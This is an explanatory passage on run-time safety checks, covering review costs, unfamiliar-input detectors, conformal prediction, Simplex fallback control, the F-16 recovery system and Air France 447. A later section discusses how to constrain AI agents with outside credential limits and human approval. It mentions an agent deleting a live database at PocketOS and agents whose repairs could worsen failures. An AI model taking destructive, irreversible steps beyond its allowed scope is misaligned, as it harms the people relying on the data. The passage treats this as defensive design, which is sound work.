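These checks take time, and a sound procedure does no good while it waits for approval. Suppose one proposed use in 50 would cause a loss 100 times what a quick recovery saves, and a review catches half of these harmful uses. On average, each review saves as much as one quick recovery (0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1), so the delay and effort it involves should lose no more than that. If the possible loss is 10,000 times larger, as it might be in a chemical plant, a review is worthwhile even if it loses the savings from thousands of quick recoveries. NASA's standard allows for this difference by having engineers rate how serious a decision is and how much the model influences it. Projects can also drop or adapt some of the standard's 43 requirements if a technical authority approves.

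Adding questions to a review makes it more thorough but also holds up more sound proposals. If each question raises a false concern about 5% of sound proposals, independently of the others, a list of 20 will hold up 64% of them. Staff who see this may start ticking boxes without reading the questions. The restart review has only three questions, each tied to something the script does, and the staff should add a fourth only if they can say what harm it would catch.

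Exemptions save work, but they encourage people to call a new use "similar". PDHonline, which offers courses for engineers, explains that exemptions such as replacement in kind let plants make some repairs without "sometimes onerous paperwork". A manager with a broken pump and a deadline therefore has a reason to describe the new pump as equivalent. Boeing's employees had a similar reason to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

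To make the word "similar" harder to misuse, the company can require any team that calls its machines similar to list how they differ and explain why each difference doesn't affect the script's three conditions. Someone outside the team should read the answer. The company can also pick some accepted requests at random and test them anyway. If 30 such tests find no problem, the rule of three puts the share of bad acceptances below about 10%. If three of the 30 fail, staff are probably using "similar" too freely.

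## Checks while a procedure is running

A *run-time check* takes a measurement while a procedure is running and stops the procedure if the result is outside a set limit. The company, for example, has approved its restart script only for web servers that store nothing. If developers start storing orders on one of those servers and nobody reads the list of changes, the approval won't protect the orders. They might still be protected if the company added a run-time check that measures a hung machine's disk activity just before the restart.

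| Part of the check | In the restart script | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sign | Disk writes per second | The hung machine keeps reporting an old figure |
| Threshold | 20 writes per second | A small but important write stays below it |
| Stopping rule | Cancel the restart if two readings in a row exceed the threshold | A write starts after the second reading |
| Safe fallback | Call an engineer | Nobody answers, or the engineer has never repaired this kind of machine |

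The threshold can't be zero, because healthy web servers write to their logs. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous writes but also cancels more harmless restarts.

A sign can also depend on the same false assumption as the procedure. The script already checks that a machine answers after the restart, but a database that has lost orders still answers. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents that release software. The deployment system once accepted a request before the new software was running, so the agents now have to check the running software itself.

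Repeating the same check does not help, just as an identical backup unit did not help Ariane 5. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on autonomous systems, recommends checking with different algorithms or sensors because they are less likely to fail together. Nuclear crews likewise monitor safety functions separately from their diagnosis. The company could compare the orders in its database with its bank's record of payments, which a restart can't erase.

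### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Disk activity is a useful sign only because somebody knew that writes were dangerous. To catch conditions that nobody has listed, a check can look for inputs unlike those in the training data. It scores each input and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

One of the simplest scores is the model's highest *softmax probability*. Suppose the company's model chooses between restarting a machine, waiting and calling an engineer. For a familiar web server, it gives these responses raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax calculation raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, and divides each result by their total. The highest probability is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. For a strange machine, the raw scores are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and the highest probability is about 0.40. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts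 the web server and raises an alarm for the strange machine.

The staff can set the threshold without examples of unfamiliar machines. If they choose the value that 95% of familiar machines exceed, about 5% of similar machines will trigger false alarms. But the score only compares the possible responses with one another. A database whose readings look exactly like a web server's will also score 0.94, and the detector will accept it.

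*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on 56 versions of an image classifier. The versions had the same architecture and training images but were trained with different methods. Up to the standard version's accuracy of about 76%, more accurate versions tended to be better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Above that, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose. The correlation was only −0.08, which is weak evidence of a decline but a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model will also detect unfamiliar inputs better. No detector was best for every version, so a company that retrains its model should test the detector again.

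An unfamiliar input may also be harmless, as when a new make of web server restarts safely. *OODBench* (2026) describes a shift in research from recognising new categories to predicting errors, which can also occur when a familiar category appears in changed conditions.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests such error prediction on models that control robots from images and written instructions. The proposed detector had an average AUC of 0.866 across 12 sets of tasks, but only 0.640 on one of them. Detectors that looked for unfamiliar patterns inside the model gave very uneven results, possibly because some successful runs also looked unfamiliar.

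### What an alarm means when most cases are safe

Suppose 1% of the company's hung machines are out of scope. A detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. In 10,000 hangs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| In scope | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are for machines that are actually out of scope. The detector is still useful, because only about 1 in 1,900 machines without an alarm is out of scope, compared with 1 in 100 overall.

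Whether the script should stop at an alarm depends on how the possible harm from continuing compares with the benefit. At a 16% risk, continuing is worthwhile only if the possible harm is less than about 5.2 times the benefit. If lost orders would cost 100 times what a quick restart saves, the script should stop, even though most alarms are false.

The engineer who answers the alarms may see it differently after finding nothing wrong 495 times. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a system that automatically pulls F-16s out of dives. During its development, a pilot warned that pilots would probably switch it off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

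A second check can remove many false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 78% of the remaining alarms will be correct. But if both checks read disk activity, a burst of log writing will set off both. Looking up what the machine stores would be a better second check.

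Error rates measured in a test may also be too low for a new kind of machine. The robot detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.760, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it let through. If both shares were 76% and 1% of runs failed, only about 3% of its alarms would be for actual failures.

### Answering only when confident

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and passes the other cases to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the company's model would be wrong about 100 of 1,000 hangs if it answered all of them. If it instead passes 200 to an engineer, answers the 800 it is most confident about, and gets 24 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3%.

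Plotting the risk at every level of coverage gives a *risk-coverage curve*. If a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, a perfect confidence score would rank those errors last, so the model could answer the other 900 cases without a mistake. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) compares image classifiers by the excess area under this curve, which corrects for differences in their overall accuracy. Its tests include images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, because a confidence score that ranks errors well on clean images may rank them poorly on blurred ones. The company's 3% risk likewise applies only to a similar mix of machines.

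*Conformal prediction* uses past cases to set a limit with a stated chance of being right. Suppose the company wants to replace the script's fixed wait with one suited to each database. A model predicts how long a database will take to come back, based on the length of its log. The staff then do the following:

1. They take 99 past restarts that the model did not learn from and subtract each predicted time from the actual time.
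2. They sort the 99 differences from smallest to largest.
3. They choose α, the share of cases in which they can accept a wait that is too short. Here it is 10%.
4. They calculate (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounding up if necessary. With *n* = 99, this is 90, so they take the 90th difference. If it is three minutes, the script waits for the predicted time plus three minutes.

The chance that this covers the next database is at least 1 − α, or 90%. The proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new difference is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th old difference. The guarantee holds even if the model predicts badly, but the script may then have to wait much longer.

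The 90% is an average over all databases. Suppose 90% of databases are small and 10% are large, and the wait is long enough for 98% of the small ones but only 18% of the large ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, but the script will interrupt 82% of the large databases before they have recovered.

If large databases later make up half of the cases, coverage will fall to 58%. The staff can correct this by weighting each past case by its kind's current share of cases divided by its earlier share. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for small databases and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for large ones. The staff use these weights, along with the weight of the new case, to find the limit. This restores the 90% guarantee if the weights are correct and the relationship between a database's features and its recovery time has not changed.

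Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. By a common rule of thumb, 100 past restarts with these weights give only about as much precision as 36 restarts from the new mix. Like the earlier reweighting of restart results, weighting can't correct for a change within one kind of case, such as slower disks, or for kinds of database missing from the past cases. In either case, the company would need to measure new restarts.

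### Handing control to a simpler system

A script can stop and wait for an engineer, but a moving vehicle needs continuous control. In the *Simplex* design, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks the machine's state. The monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller if the machine nears a state from which that controller could not recover it. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the simpler controller does not need to do everything the unverified one does.

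The monitor has to switch well before an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed but can no longer stop in time. A car moving at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should start the braking while the car is at least 27 metres away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a similar margin, based on how fast the system's state can change and how long passes between checks.

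Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a pole balanced upright on a rotating arm. A neural network normally kept the pole balanced. The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into an instability index, which was 0 at perfect balance. Below 1, the simpler controller should be able to recover the pole. The monitor switched to the simpler controller when the index reached 1 and switched back only when it fell below 0.1. The gap between the two values prevented rapid switching back and forth. After a strong push, the simpler controller steadied the pole and the network took over again.

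A full guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could push the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because the computer had little time to spare, their estimate of the safe region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. This was reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but they advise designers of such systems to take the prediction into account. The design also depends on the monitor and the simpler controller running in every control cycle. As *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, an operating system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection.

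The F-16 system applies the same idea with a human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system uses the same manoeuvre for every recovery, so engineers could verify it in advance. The manoeuvre also resembles what pilots learn to do.

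### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft had been cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly it by hand.

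According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, neither co-pilot had received in-flight training at high altitude in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They noticed they had lost the speed readings but did not start the procedure. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. It left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right one for at most 61.

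The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because below that speed the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings it needed as invalid. Airliners never fly that slowly in normal flight, so this rule had little effect until the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he apparently responded by raising the nose, which silenced the warning but prolonged the stall.

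He may also have been misapplying a procedure. The BEA thinks he may have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the instructions for a stall warning at take-off and used it in cruise. The *flight director*, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, may have encouraged this by showing nose-up commands. It had disappeared when the speed readings failed, then came back by itself in a different mode, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until somebody pressed a button. The flight director could resume guidance during the emergency, unlike the pendulum's monitor, which returned control to the network only after the pole was nearly steady.

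When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in stable cruise, and the co-pilots could probably have kept it safe with suitable pitch and thrust until the speed readings returned. The weakness was relying on a fallback that the crew had hardly practised. They had trained for stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. In earlier cases of lost airspeed, aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities therefore thought the procedure kept the risk under control, but they had overlooked that crews often did not use it.

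Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts a similar problem when companies let AI agents respond to computer failures and call engineers only if the agents can't fix them. By then, the agent's attempted repairs may have made the failure worse, and the engineer has to understand both the original failure and the effects of the repairs. No documented case supports this forecast, but companies could prepare by making the agent stop after one failed repair and hand over a record of what it changed. Engineers should also practise taking over from the agent.

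### Self-checks and limits outside the agent

The company could instruct its agent to confirm, before each step, that it is working on a test system. This takes little work to set up, and the agent can use details that no fixed rule mentions. Such prompts can help. For example, models rejected more impossible engineering problems after their answer form included the status "flawed". But an agent that has mistaken the live database for a copy may make the same mistake when it checks. People have this problem too. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had not recognised that the plane was in a stall, so they could not have confirmed that they were responding to it correctly.

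A limit outside the agent works whatever the agent concludes. If the agent's password is valid only for the test database, the live database will reject its commands. Such a limit could prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS, provided the agent can't obtain another password. It will fail, though, if somebody mistakenly gives the test account access to the live database.

Limits set outside the agent also block useful work. An agent confined to the test system, for example, can't repair the live one. To allow such repairs, the company could let the agent prepare them and require an engineer's approval before any irreversible step. The approval request should include facts from outside the agent. If the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, an engineer who sees only "Delete the test copy?" has no way to notice from the request, but could catch the mistake if it also said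 that the database received 40 orders in the past hour. Harmless and reversible steps should go ahead without approval, or the engineer may start approving requests without reading them.

Pang and colleagues combined these methods at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product. Each approval covered one exact version of the code in one environment, so permission to release it for testing did not allow a release to customers. In one case, the code changed after approval, and the workflow cancelled the approval and blocked reuse of the old test results. Only people could release software to customers. Some other prohibitions were weaker because they existed only as instructions to the agent.

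The company's audit covered five proposed code changes that reached the approval stage for a test release. Three went ahead and two stopped, which shows that the workflow can stop. The audit had no comparison group, so it does not show how many harmful releases the workflow prevented.

### When stopping is dangerous

All these checks rely on stopping being safer than continuing. If stopping does the same harm whether or not the alarm is right, and only 16% of alarms are right, stopping is worthwhile only when continuing outside the tested conditions would do more than about 6.2 times as much harm. Stopping a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway may not meet that condition.

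The number of false alarms people can accept depends on what happens after a stop. Hobbs and colleagues compare the F-16's automatic pull-up system with lift doors. A lift that wrongly detects somebody in the doorway causes little trouble because people can usually take the stairs. An unnecessary pull-up in a fighter can interrupt a mission or put the pilot in danger. The system's designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The pull-up must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a part the system depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt it.

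The fallback has to suit the machine. A car can pull over and park, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, for example by circling at a safe height. When a machine cannot reach a safe state, it may be better to respond to an alarm by slowing down or gathering more information before deciding.

Software can have unsafe stopping points too. Suppose the company moves its orders from MyISAM to InnoDB with a script that copies them in batches, then deletes each batch from the old database. If the script stops after copying a batch but before deleting it, those orders will be in both databases and the warehouse may send them twice. The script should normally finish its current batch before it responds to an alarm. If the disk is failing, it should stop at once and give the engineer a list of the orders in the unfinished batch, because duplicate orders are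 easier to correct than lost ones.
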